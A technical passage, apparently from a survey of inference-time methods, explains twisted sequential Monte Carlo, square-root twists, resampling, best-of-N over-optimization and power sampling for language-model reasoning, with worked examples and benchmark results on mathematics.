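The only condition is that the twist and the proposal must be positive wherever a success is still possible. The sampler discards any prefix whose twist is zero, so the estimate leaves out every success that begins with it.

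An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in every run. With constant twists, $p = 0.01$, 32 particles and no effective resampling, the estimate is zero in 72 percent of runs and at least $1/32$ in the rest, although its expected value is $p$.

The response a run returns lacks even this guarantee. With two particles and exact values as twists in the two-branch case, the sampler returns a passing response in 34 percent of runs, and 53 percent of those responses begin with B, when the correct share is 50 percent. The bias arises because each run returns one response, whatever its $\hat p$. The average $\hat p$ is 0.9 for runs that start with two B particles and 0.1 for runs that start with two A particles. Weighting each run's response by its $\hat p$ would restore the equal split, but this requires more than one run.

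The bias shrinks as $N$ grows, and in the limit SMC samples exactly from its target. At any finite $N$, the distribution of the returned response is too complicated to write down because it involves a sum over every possible set of particles. Proofs and experiments can therefore only bound the distribution's accuracy indirectly.

### The best twist and the best proposal

The best twist is proportional to $V$ because it makes the intermediate target the conditioned model's distribution over the first $t$ tokens. The particles that survive each round of resampling are then approximate samples of the beginnings of successful responses.

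Given a set of twists, Zhao and colleagues derive the proposal that minimizes the variance of the weights at the next step. They call it the *twist-induced proposal*:

$$q(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\psi_t(ha)}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid h)\,\psi_t(hb)}.$$

With $\psi = V$ this is the next-step rule. Substituting it into the weight gives

$$w_t = \frac{\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid h)\,\psi_t(hb)}{\psi_{t-1}(h)},$$

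which does not depend on the step that the particle took. When the twists are exact values, this equals 1 at every step after the first, so all particles have equal weights and resampling is unnecessary. With a learned $\hat V$, the weight measures how far the network disagrees with itself. If it scores a prefix at 0.2 but its scores for the next steps average 0.3, the particle gets a weight of 1.5. SMC uses this disagreement to correct errors that a single guided pass would keep.

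The sum over $b$ is practical for single tokens because one network can score the whole vocabulary at once. The last token is an exception, since a separate verifier would have to check a complete response for every token in the vocabulary. For that token, Zhao and colleagues use a learned approximation of the verdict in the proposal, then apply the true verdict in the weight.

One experiment compared proposals on a task with a 0/1 target. The task was to sample continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a" from a small model, with 33 million parameters and trained on children's stories, such that a classifier judged the story toxic with more than 99 percent probability. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and importance sampling from the base model generally found no successes. SMC with learned twists and the base model as proposal came close to the target but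 needed many particles. The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer, and resampling neither helped nor hurt when using it.

### The square root of the value

Feng and colleagues work with whole lines of reasoning, for which this sum is infeasible to compute, so they use the base model to propose steps. They also argue that an approximation to the ideal proposal would have highly variable weights, because the two can differ greatly over a step of many tokens. But with the base model as the proposal, $V$ is no longer the best twist for keeping the variance of the weights low.

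To find the best one, fix the target $\pi_t$ and choose the target before it, $\pi_{t-1}$. With both targets scaled to sum to 1, the weight is $\pi_t(ha)/\big(q(a \mid h)\,\pi_{t-1}(h)\big)$. Its mean is 1, so the variance is lowest when the mean square is lowest:

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \sum_h \frac{c(h)}{\pi_{t-1}(h)}, \qquad c(h) = \sum_a \frac{\pi_t(ha)^2}{q(a \mid h)}.$$

Minimizing this while keeping the sum of $\pi_{t-1}$ at 1 gives $\pi_{t-1}(h) \propto \sqrt{c(h)}$, by the method of Lagrange multipliers.

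Now take the last step, where $\pi_T(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)v(y)/p$ and $q$ is the base model. One factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)$ cancels, which leaves

$$c(h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)^2}{p^2} \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,v(ha)^2 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)^2}{p^2}\,V(h).$$

The second equality holds because a 0/1 verdict equals its own square. The best target is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)\sqrt{V(h)}$, so the best twist is $\sqrt{V}$. The same result holds at every earlier step, back to the prompt, because squaring $\sqrt{V}$ gives $V$, and averaging $V$ over next steps gives $V$ at the current step.

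With a graded reward, the twist would be the square root of the expected squared reward. A prefix that always earns 0.5 and a prefix that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise have the same value, but their twists would be 0.5 and 0.71. The less predictable prefix should get more particles because its expected reward takes more samples to estimate.

Douc, Moulines and Olsson (2007) derive an earlier result of this kind, outside language models, in *On the auxiliary particle filter*. They study an SMC method in which the user can choose the resampling weights freely. The weights that minimize their formula for the variance also involve a square root, and the paper relates this to stratified sampling, where groups that vary more get more samples. These weights depend on the quantity being estimated.

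Suppose the base model reaches two prefixes equally often, one with value 0.01 and one with value 0.81, so that $p = 0.41$. Resampling in proportion to $V$ favours the second prefix 81 to 1, and resampling in proportion to $\sqrt V$ favours it 9 to 1. The table compares both methods with using no twist, assuming that the resampled particles follow the intermediate target and that the base model then completes them.

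| Twist | Particles at the stronger prefix | Chance that a particle passes | Weight of a success from the weaker prefix, relative to the stronger | Variance of a particle's overall weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 41% | 1 | 0.242 |
| $\sqrt V$ | 90% | 73% | 9 | 0.082 |
| $V$ | 99% | 80% | 81 | 0.242 |

Resampling by $V$ nearly doubles the pass rate but leaves the variance exactly the same as without a twist. With 82 particles, only about one is at the weaker prefix. That particle usually fails, but when it passes, it has as much weight as 81 successes from the stronger prefix, and more than half of the total weight. Resampling by $\sqrt V$ instead puts about eight particles at the weaker prefix, and a single success there has about 13 percent of the total weight.

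Which twist is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants one accepted response cares mainly about the chance of passing, which favours $V$. Feng and colleagues add up weights to vote on the final answer, so they want low variance, which favours $\sqrt V$. They got better accuracy from $\sqrt V$ than from $V$ with a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. However, they used learned values, and the square root also reduces the effect of errors in those values. If $\hat V$ is ten times too low, the prefix gets only about three times too few copies. The experiment does not separate this benefit from the lower variance in the derivation.

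The derivation is greedy, since it optimizes each target for the next step instead of minimizing the variance of the whole run. Its result is also specific to using the base model as the proposal. With the ideal proposal, the same formula gives $V$.

### Degeneracy and when to resample

Without resampling, a particle's weight is the product of its weights at every step so far, and these products drift apart. As Gerber and colleagues note, the largest share of the total soon approaches 1. Most of the computation then goes into particles that hardly count. This is *weight degeneracy*, and the usual measure of it is the *effective sample size*,

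$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w^i\right)^2}{\sum_i (w^i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For the four particles above, with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, it is 2.9. With square-root twists it would be 3.6. When each weight is 1 for a response that passed and 0 for one that failed, it is the number of responses that passed.

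Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are, so a high value can be misleading. With constant twists, the 32 particles have an effective sample size of 32 until the verifier checks them, and in most runs they all fail. Resampling also resets the weights to equal values, so the effective sample size returns to $N$ even if every particle is a copy of the same prefix.

Resampling evens out the weights but reduces variety. Copies of a particle share every token generated before the copying, and each round ends some of the remaining lines of descent. If 32 equally weighted particles go through 100 rounds of multinomial resampling, two particles picked at random at the end descend from the same original particle 96 percent of the time. A sampler that resamples after every token can reach 100 rounds within a paragraph, so its 32 finished responses may all begin with the same sentences.

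This loss matters less to someone who wants a single response, because the shared opening can still vary across runs as it should under the conditioned model. It is a bigger problem for someone who treats the 32 responses from one run as separate solutions, or their agreement on an answer as independent confirmation.

Samplers therefore resample selectively. They can wait until the effective sample size falls below a threshold, multiplying the weights together in the meantime. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on toxic stories, this gave results similar to those from resampling at every step. Feng and colleagues instead use fixed rules, with no resampling during the first 50 tokens and at most five rounds per problem. They use the stratified scheme and, to save resources, resample within batches of 40 rather than across all 240 solutions. This also prevents an overrated prefix from taking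 over more than its own batch.

Fewer rounds also save time, because particles that finish a line of reasoning early have to wait for the others before the sampler can compare them. Feng and colleagues list this delay as a limitation and suggest resampling after a fixed number of tokens instead. A completed response gets a weight of 1 in each remaining round.

When estimating an average or holding a vote, it is better to use the final particles with their weights than to resample them first. Douc and colleagues prove that a second round of resampling at the end of each step only increases the variance, at least when the number of particles stays the same.

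### Particle filtering, SMC and twisted SMC

In statistics, *particle filter* and *sequential Monte Carlo* are usually two names for the same family of methods, and Gerber et al. and Douc et al. both use them that way. The word "filter" comes from the tracking problem, where the filter distribution describes the current hidden state given the measurements so far.

Zhao and colleagues draw a narrower distinction between filtering SMC, which builds its intermediate targets from information that has already arrived, and *twisted* SMC, which also takes account of information still to come. When the only reward is a 0/1 score on the complete response, a filtering method has no reward information to use until the last step, so any SMC method that makes progress on this problem before then is twisted in their sense.

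Other authors use the terms "SMC" and "twisted SMC" differently. For Feng and colleagues, standard SMC targets the true distribution over prefixes, while twisted SMC allows other targets, such as the one with $\sqrt V$. Zhu and Lu use "SMC" for a sampler with weights $\hat V(ha)/\hat V(h)$, and call $\hat V$ an approximate reward model. With the base model as proposal, this is the same algorithm as Zhao and colleagues' twisted SMC. A method's weight formula, including the formula at the last step, is a better guide than its name to the distribution it samples from.

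## Searching for one good answer versus sampling from the conditioned model

A user who needs one working program may not care how often the success-conditioned model would have produced it. Many methods that spend extra computation on generation just search for the best response. Search and sampling both generate many candidates, score them and discard most, but only sampling is meant to match the conditioned model's probabilities.

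Given a score $s(y)$, *search* aims to return a response with the highest score. *Sampling* aims to return each response $y$ with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}(y)$ that the success-conditioned model assigns to it. One response is enough to tell whether a search has succeeded, but checking a sampler takes many runs because any single accepted response is consistent with the target distribution.

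### Breaking ties among accepted responses

When the score is either 0 or 1, all accepted responses tie for the highest score, so a search needs another rule to choose among them. The table applies four such rules to the earlier example with $p = 0.2$, in which the accepted responses have probabilities of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 under the base model and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the conditioned model.

| Tie-breaker | What the search returns | TV from the conditioned model |
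|---|---|---|
| Highest base probability | Always the first response | 0.4 |
| Highest learned score | Always the response the score ranks highest | 0.9 if that is the third |
| Random choice among distinct responses | Each response a third of the time | 0.27 |
| First success in independent draws from the base model | The responses in the ratio 6:3:1 | 0 |

Drawing responses from the base model one at a time and returning the first success is rejection sampling, so a search that stops at its first success can sample exactly from the conditioned model. This holds only if the order in which candidates arrive doesn't depend on their content. A program that generates 32 responses in parallel and returns the first to finish and pass favours short ones. A tree search that stops at its first success favours the branches it explores early.

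### Where the common methods belong

*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step and does not use the verifier. It may not find the most probable response. If a model gives probability 0.44 to the two-token response "ab" and 0.28 each to "ba" and "bb", the most probable first token is "b", so greedy decoding misses "ab" and returns a response with probability 0.28.

*Beam search* keeps the $K$ most probable prefixes at each step, and greedy decoding is the case $K = 1$. Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* that beam search returns the most probable response if $K$ is large enough. For reasoning tasks, a PRM's score often replaces the probability. Quamar and colleagues describe a version that extends each of $k$ prefixes with $k$ new blocks of text, scores all $k^2$ results and keeps the best $k$. This would not be a sampler even if the prefix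 values were exact. In the earlier two-branch case, where A has value 0.1 and B has value 0.9, a beam of width one drops A whenever B is among the candidates.

*Monte Carlo tree search* also records the branches it has set aside and can return to them. Another method, DVTS, runs several independent trees so that they do not all get stuck in the same place. Both methods are still designed to find high-scoring answers.

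Rejection sampling and SMC with the verifier at the last step are samplers, but particle filtering with a PRM often combines sampling with search. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) targets the base model conditioned on the PRM accepting every step. This target multiplies the base probability by all the step scores, so it differs from the success-conditioned model. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) samples prefixes in proportion to their weights, but its last step is a search that returns the finished response with the highest PRM score.

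### Best-of-N as a distribution

*Best-of-N* draws $N$ responses independently and returns the one with the highest score. Take an exact verifier as the score, break ties at random, and return a random failure if nothing passes. This is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal, plus a rule for runs in which nothing passes. Given the verdicts, the responses that passed are independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ and those that failed are independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-}$. The choice among them depends only on the verdicts and on chance, so it leaves both distributions intact:

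$$\pi_N = s_N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} + (1 - s_N)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-}, \qquad s_N = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

The optimal policy at a fixed KL strength $\beta$ is a mixture of the same two distributions. Setting its pass rate $p^*$ equal to $s_N$ and simplifying gives

$$e^{1/\beta} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} (1-p)^{-j}.$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $N = 8$, the pass rate is 0.83, the sum is 19.8 and $\beta$ is about 0.33. On this prompt, best-of-8 produces each response with the same probability as a perfectly trained policy at that KL strength.

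The $N$ that matches a given $\beta$ depends on the prompt. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt. Best-of-N multiplies them by about $N$ on a very hard prompt and by more on an easier one, because every term in the sum is at least 1. Matching $\beta = 0.1$ takes about 39 samples when $p = 0.2$ and about 21,800 when $p$ is one in a million.

### When a learned score does the choosing

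The proof fails if the choice depends on anything besides the verdicts and chance. Suppose a learned score ranks the responses without ties, and let $u$ be the share of base-model responses that score below $y$. When each individual response is rare, best-of-N multiplies the probability of $y$ by about $N u^{N-1}$. At $N = 8$, this factor is nearly 8 at the top of the ranking and 0.06 at the median, so best-of-N changes the relative probabilities of correct responses with different scores. As $N$ grows, the output concentrates on the highest-scoring response the model can produce, even if it is incorrect.

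In the next table, a failure with base probability 0.01 ranks first by score. The three correct responses come next, with the least probable one first, followed by all the other failures.

| | $N = 1$ | $N = 8$ | $N = 14$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct response | 0.12 | 0.319 | 0.230 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Second correct response | 0.06 | 0.313 | 0.386 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
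| Third correct response | 0.02 | 0.139 | 0.216 | 0.318 | 0.000 |
| Overrated failure | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.131 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Other failures | 0.79 | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Chance of a correct response | 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.366 | 0.000 |

This score ranks every correct response above almost 99 percent of the failures. Best-of-14 is right 83 percent of the time, but best-of-1000 is almost always wrong. Researchers call this decline *over-optimization*.

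Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much it can cost. They measure the score's error by $\varepsilon^2$, its mean squared difference from the true reward over base-model responses. They also use the *coverage* of a comparison policy $\pi^*$,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is large when the base model rarely produces the responses that $\pi^*$ favours. For the success-conditioned model the ratio is $1/p$ on every accepted response, so $C = 1/p$.

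With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough samples, best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy's reward by at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term covers the risk that none of the samples is good, and shrinks with $N$. The second covers the risk that selecting by score yields a bad sample, and grows with $N$. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss grows like $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the second term.

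Even the best choice of $N$ only lowers the guarantee to about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, while no algorithm can guarantee better than about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. If $C\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Binary rewards suit best-of-N, which reaches the better rate, up to a logarithm, when the largest value of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is no bigger than its average under $\pi^*$. For the success-conditioned model, both equal $1/p$. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why their algorithm often had no statistically significant advantage over best-of-N in their experiments. They expect a larger difference where the evaluation also checks the proof. But a stricter check that still returns 0 or 1 would only lower $p$, and the largest and average ratios would remain equal.

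Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-square penalty, which punishes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. Its target is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned score and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The program estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of responses and then uses rejection sampling. An overrated response can gain a factor of only about $1/\beta$, compared with up to $e^{1/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. Once $N$ is large enough, drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee.

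With an exact verifier, this target is the success-conditioned model whenever $\beta \leq p$. In that range $\lambda = 1 - \beta/p$, so the probability of each accepted response is multiplied by $1/p$ and that of each rejected response is zero. Under the KL penalty, the target matches the success-conditioned model only in the limit.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on grade-school mathematics, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem. With a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4 percent. They used the best $\beta$ for InferenceTimePessimism but did not tune $N$ for best-of-N, so the results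 are stronger evidence of the danger of a large $N$ than of which algorithm is better.

### How sharper weights turn a sampler into a search

Raising prefix values to a power $\gamma$ before using them as weights moves a sampler towards search as $\gamma$ grows. In the two-branch case, the odds of taking B are $9^{\gamma - 1}$ to 1, which is even at $\gamma = 1$, 9 to 1 at $\gamma = 2$ and 729 to 1 at $\gamma = 4$. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the sampler keeps only the highest-valued prefixes, as in beam search. Twisted SMC can correct for this at its last step, since $V^\gamma$ is a valid twist, but only if some particles from A remain to be upweighted.

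A PRM can sharpen the weights unintentionally. Giannone and colleagues had a model finish partial solutions of 1,000 tokens and found that the PRM's scores were higher than the model's success rate. During generation, confident early scores made the weights very uneven, so a few prefixes dominated before there was enough reasoning to tell which of them would work.

Their remedy is to divide the scores by a temperature before exponentiating them. After $t$ of $T$ steps, the temperature is $\frac{N}{\text{ESS}}(1 - t/T)$, where ESS is the effective sample size. They do this only in the first half of generation, and only when ESS is at most $N/2$. For example, a quarter of the way through, with an ESS of $N/4$, the temperature is 3, which reduces one particle's tenfold advantage over another to a factor of 2.2. This keeps more prefixes, and Giannone and colleagues found that it improved accuracy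 on hard problems. But it does not make the scores equal to prefix values, so the greater variety isn't evidence that the particles follow the conditioned model.

A small $\beta$ has a similar effect in the blockwise method of Quamar and colleagues. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the chance of accepting a low-scoring block also goes to zero, so the program ends up keeping the best of a fixed number of attempts.

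### Power sampling

*Power sampling* uses neither a verifier nor a reward model. It raises the base model's probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha > 1$ and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')^{\alpha}}.$$

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed it as a substitute for reinforcement learning, on the theory that such training mostly raises the probability of responses that were already likely. They report that it nearly matches reinforcement learning on the kind of problem used in training, sometimes beats it on other kinds, and has a higher pass@k.

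The power distribution raises the probability of each whole response to the power $\alpha$, whereas low-temperature sampling raises each token's probability separately. In the two-token example above, with $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling gives "a" a weight of $0.44^2 = 0.194$ and the other first token a weight of $0.56^2 = 0.314$, so it starts with "a" 38 percent of the time. Power sampling also gives "a" a weight of 0.194, but it gives the other token $0.28^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.157$, so it starts with "a" 55 percent of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first token that leads to one likely response over a token that leads to several less likely ones.

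Normalizing this distribution would require a sum over all responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It picks a random position in the current response, rewrites everything after it, and then either keeps the new version or goes back to the old one. If the base model does the rewriting, the program accepts the new version $y'$ with probability

$$\min\!\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right\}.$$

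At $\alpha = 4$, it accepts a version ten times less probable than the current one only once in a thousand proposals. (Starting from a passing response and accepting every rewrite that passes would make the same algorithm converge to the success-conditioned model.)

Convergence can be very slow, and later work tries to speed it up. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs one chain at a low power to explore and another at a high power, and swaps responses between them. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses $N$ particles instead, which is faster but needs roughly $N$ times as much memory for the model's cached computations. The paper acknowledges that sharpening cannot help if the base model gives correct solutions negligible probability.

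Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. With 64 particles and $\alpha = 4$, the effective sample size in Power-SMC fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling, and the final particles had only six distinct prefixes. The probabilities of the returned responses hardly changed with $\alpha$, although they should if the responses were real samples from the power distribution. Metropolis–Hastings accepted almost exclusively more likely responses, which made it close to hill climbing.

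Talwar and colleagues then replaced the random resampling with a plain search that periodically copies the most probable prefixes. This search recovered most of the accuracy gains. They also trained a model to match the power distribution more closely than the samplers do, but the benefits were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. Both results suggest that power sampling's gains come from finding likely responses rather than from drawing them in the right proportions.

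### When likely answers are right

Power sampling relies on an assumption that a later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states directly: among responses to one prompt, those the base model considers more probable are more often correct. A formula from Zenn and Geiping makes the role of this assumption precise. Applied to the verdict $v$, it is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[v] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(v,\, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

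Raising $\alpha$ therefore helps on a prompt if and only if passing responses are, on average, more likely than failing ones under the current power distribution.

Zenn and Geiping measured the relationship between probability and correctness for eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Across different problems in the same benchmark, more probable responses tended to be correct more often, most clearly in mathematics. Power sampling depends on the comparison among responses to the same problem, and there they found no consistent correlation, though it tended to be stronger on problems the model usually solved. Changing a method's settings to produce more probable responses lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. Most of the tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters and responses of at most 3,072 tokens, so they provide little evidence about large models that reason at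 length.

One common mistake can make the assumption false. Suppose the three correct responses have their usual probabilities of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 and give the same final answer. One flawed response has probability 0.15, and 65 other failures have probability 0.01 each, all with different answers.

| | Base model | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha \to \infty$ | Conditioned on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
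| Correct answer | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Common wrong answer | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| All other answers | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 4$, a single response is more likely to be correct than under the base model, but a majority vote over many responses would choose the wrong answer, while the same vote under the base model would choose the right one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports experiments with a similar result. Switching from base-model samples to power samples at $\alpha = 4$ lowered the accuracy of votes over eight responses in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points.

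Yang and colleagues also show that the same $\alpha$ changes the distribution of responses much more for some prompts than for others. For $\alpha$ near 1, the KL divergence from the base model is about $\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}$ times the variance of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and this variance differs widely between prompts. Their alternative ranks the responses to each prompt by probability and limits how much the top ones can gain.

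Combining power sampling with a verifier removes the wrong answers. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$ by a reward. If that reward is the verifier's final verdict, $\alpha = 1$ gives the success-conditioned model, and $\alpha \to \infty$ gives the most probable accepted response, the same one a search would return if it broke ties by base probability. At $\alpha = 4$, every sampled response in the example passes, but the first correct one appears 94 percent of the time, up from 60 percent at $\alpha = 1$.

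### The case for searching

If the goal is one correct answer and the score is reliable, reproducing the conditioned model's proportions wastes effort. In the two-branch case, a program given the values of both branches can start with B and retry from there until a response passes, which takes 1.1 completions on average. To sample from the conditioned model, it would have to start with A half the time and retry from A, which takes ten completions on average. This raises the overall average to 5.6, the same as for rejection sampling from the prompt. Values for later steps would reduce the number of completions needed in both cases, but a sampler would still have to visit branches that seldom succeed.

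Search also requires less of the score than sampling does, because it uses only the ranking of responses. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so search returns the same response, but it changes the target of a sampler that uses the scores as weights. Puri and colleagues argue the opposite, citing the classic result that the most probable point of a distribution depends on how the distribution is parameterized. That result applies to continuous variables, but text is discrete, and relabelling the responses does not change which one is most probable.

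An advocate of sampling can reply that correct rankings are hardest to guarantee at the top, where a wide search ends up. Puri and colleagues make the same argument, that a distribution's peak is more sensitive to errors in the score than the bulk of its probability is. In the best-of-N example, suppose the score is 1 for the overrated failure, 0.9 for the correct responses and 0.1 for everything else. A sampler that multiplies base probabilities by these scores returns the overrated failure 4 percent of the time and a correct response 67 percent of the time, however long it runs.

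Sampling from the conditioned model is much more accurate than best-of-1,000 but less accurate than best-of-14, which was right 83 percent of the time. A searcher who can choose a moderate $N$ using problems with known answers therefore has little reason to switch to sampling, as long as new problems resemble those. Sampling also protects only against errors that the base model rarely makes. If the base model produced the overrated failure with probability 0.3, the sampler would return that failure more often than a correct response.

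### The case for sampling

Some uses depend on the proportions of different kinds of solutions, such as the share of programs passing a test suite that also contain a security flaw. Samples from the success-conditioned model estimate this share directly, while a search that always returns the same program can only give 0 or 100 percent. Proportions also matter in training data, because a network trained on the output of a search learns the solutions the search returns most often and may lose the others.

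Voting needs independent evidence about which answer is right. If a search guided by one PRM returns eight responses, a single error in the PRM can affect them all. Samples from a distribution guided by the same PRM share its bias too, but they also reflect how many different routes lead to each answer. Yang and colleagues add that a high pass@k does not show that a method has preserved this variety, since pass@k depends only on the total probability of success, not on how that probability is spread across the successful responses.

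Someone who wants variety can also search for it directly, by running separate search trees or rejecting solutions that resemble earlier ones. The conditioned model may itself offer little variety, since it strongly favours one correct solution if the base model does. In the $p = 0.2$ example, ten independent samples miss the third correct response 35 percent of the time, while a search that rejects repeats would continue until it found all three. The sampler's advantage is that its proportions have a definite meaning, but only if it reaches its target distribution. In some later experiments, less faithful sampling gives more accurate answers.

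## Results on mathematics and code

The main tests of SMC on reasoning tasks measure how often the final answer is right, not whether the responses follow the success-conditioned model's distribution. The sampler has no answer key, so a learned score guides the particles and usually helps choose the final answer too. The table lists four studies on mathematics. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

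| Study | Generators | Score that guides resampling | Responses per problem | Main benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Llemma-7B, DeepSeek-7B | Square root of a value learned from the generator's own responses | 240, in batches of 40 | GSM8K, MATH500 |
| Puri and colleagues | Llama 3 with 1B and 8B parameters, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 64 in the main comparison | MATH500, AIME 2024 |
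| Giannone and colleagues | Qwen2.5 with 1.5B and 7B, Qwen3 with 0.6B and 1.7B | The same PRM | 2 to 32 | AIME 2024 and 2025, four others |
| Golowich and colleagues | Qwen2.5 with 1B | The same PRM | 32 | MATH500, AIME 2024 and 2025 |

### Adding resampling to a vote

Feng and colleagues were the first to use twisted SMC to improve voting over a model's solutions. They fine-tuned each generator on step-by-step solutions and sampled from its 20 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7. The twist came from a value network built from the same pretrained model as the generator. After at most five rounds of resampling, they chose the answer to each problem by a vote over 240 responses, weighted using the value network. The other voting methods also used 240 responses.

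| Percent solved | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy response | 38.2 | 19.4 | 61.2 | 30.8 |
| Majority vote | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Vote weighted by a score for complete solutions | 78.7 | 43.0 | 86.6 | 55.0 |
| Vote weighted by a PRM trained on human labels | 73.6 | 43.2 | 87.0 | 55.2 |
| Vote weighted by a PRM trained on rollouts | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 52.6 |
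| Twisted SMC, equal votes | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Twisted SMC, weighted votes | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

The fairest baseline for the whole method is the network that scores complete solutions, because it was trained on the same responses as the value network. Twisted SMC beats it by 1.7 to 5.8 points.

The row with equal votes isolates the effect of resampling. It beats an ordinary majority vote by 5.6 and 3.1 points on GSM8K, and by 3.0 and 2.8 points on MATH500. For DeepSeek-7B on MATH500, the full method gains 8.0 points over a majority vote, and 5.2 of those come from the weights. This split slightly understates the sampler's contribution, because a square-root twist deliberately leaves too many particles on weak prefixes and uses the final weights to correct for that. An equal vote omits this correction.

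On 500 problems, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gain of 3 points in one column is weak evidence. But the gains recur in all four columns and on a further 500 MATH problems from the validation set. On those further problems, the full method solved 50.8 percent with Llemma and 61.6 percent with DeepSeek, compared with 46.8 and 58.4 percent for the best baseline. The method also beat the baselines with batches of 10, 20, 40 and 80 particles. MultiArith, a set of easy word problems, left little room for improvement. The full method solved 98.9 percent of it with DeepSeek, the same as a vote weighted by a PRM.

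Some of the published examples show how the value network scores partial solutions. In one problem, six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, form a regular hexagon, and the task is to find the hexagon's perimeter. One partial solution divided 21 by six and got a perimeter of 3.5 inches. It received a value of 0.02 and a resampling weight of 0.27. Another correctly found that each side is 7 inches. It received a value of 0.36 and a weight of 1.37, so its expected number of copies was about five times as high.

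In another example, the sampler discarded a prefix that already contained the right answer. Asked for 1 raised to an enormous power, the model immediately answered 1, but then looked for a pattern and made a false claim about even powers. This prefix had a value of 0.09, and the sampler copied one with a value of 0.18 that reached the answer without the mistake. The contrastive loss determines values only up to a constant factor, so they need not be probabilities, and a prefix that has already solved the problem can have a value as low as 0.18.

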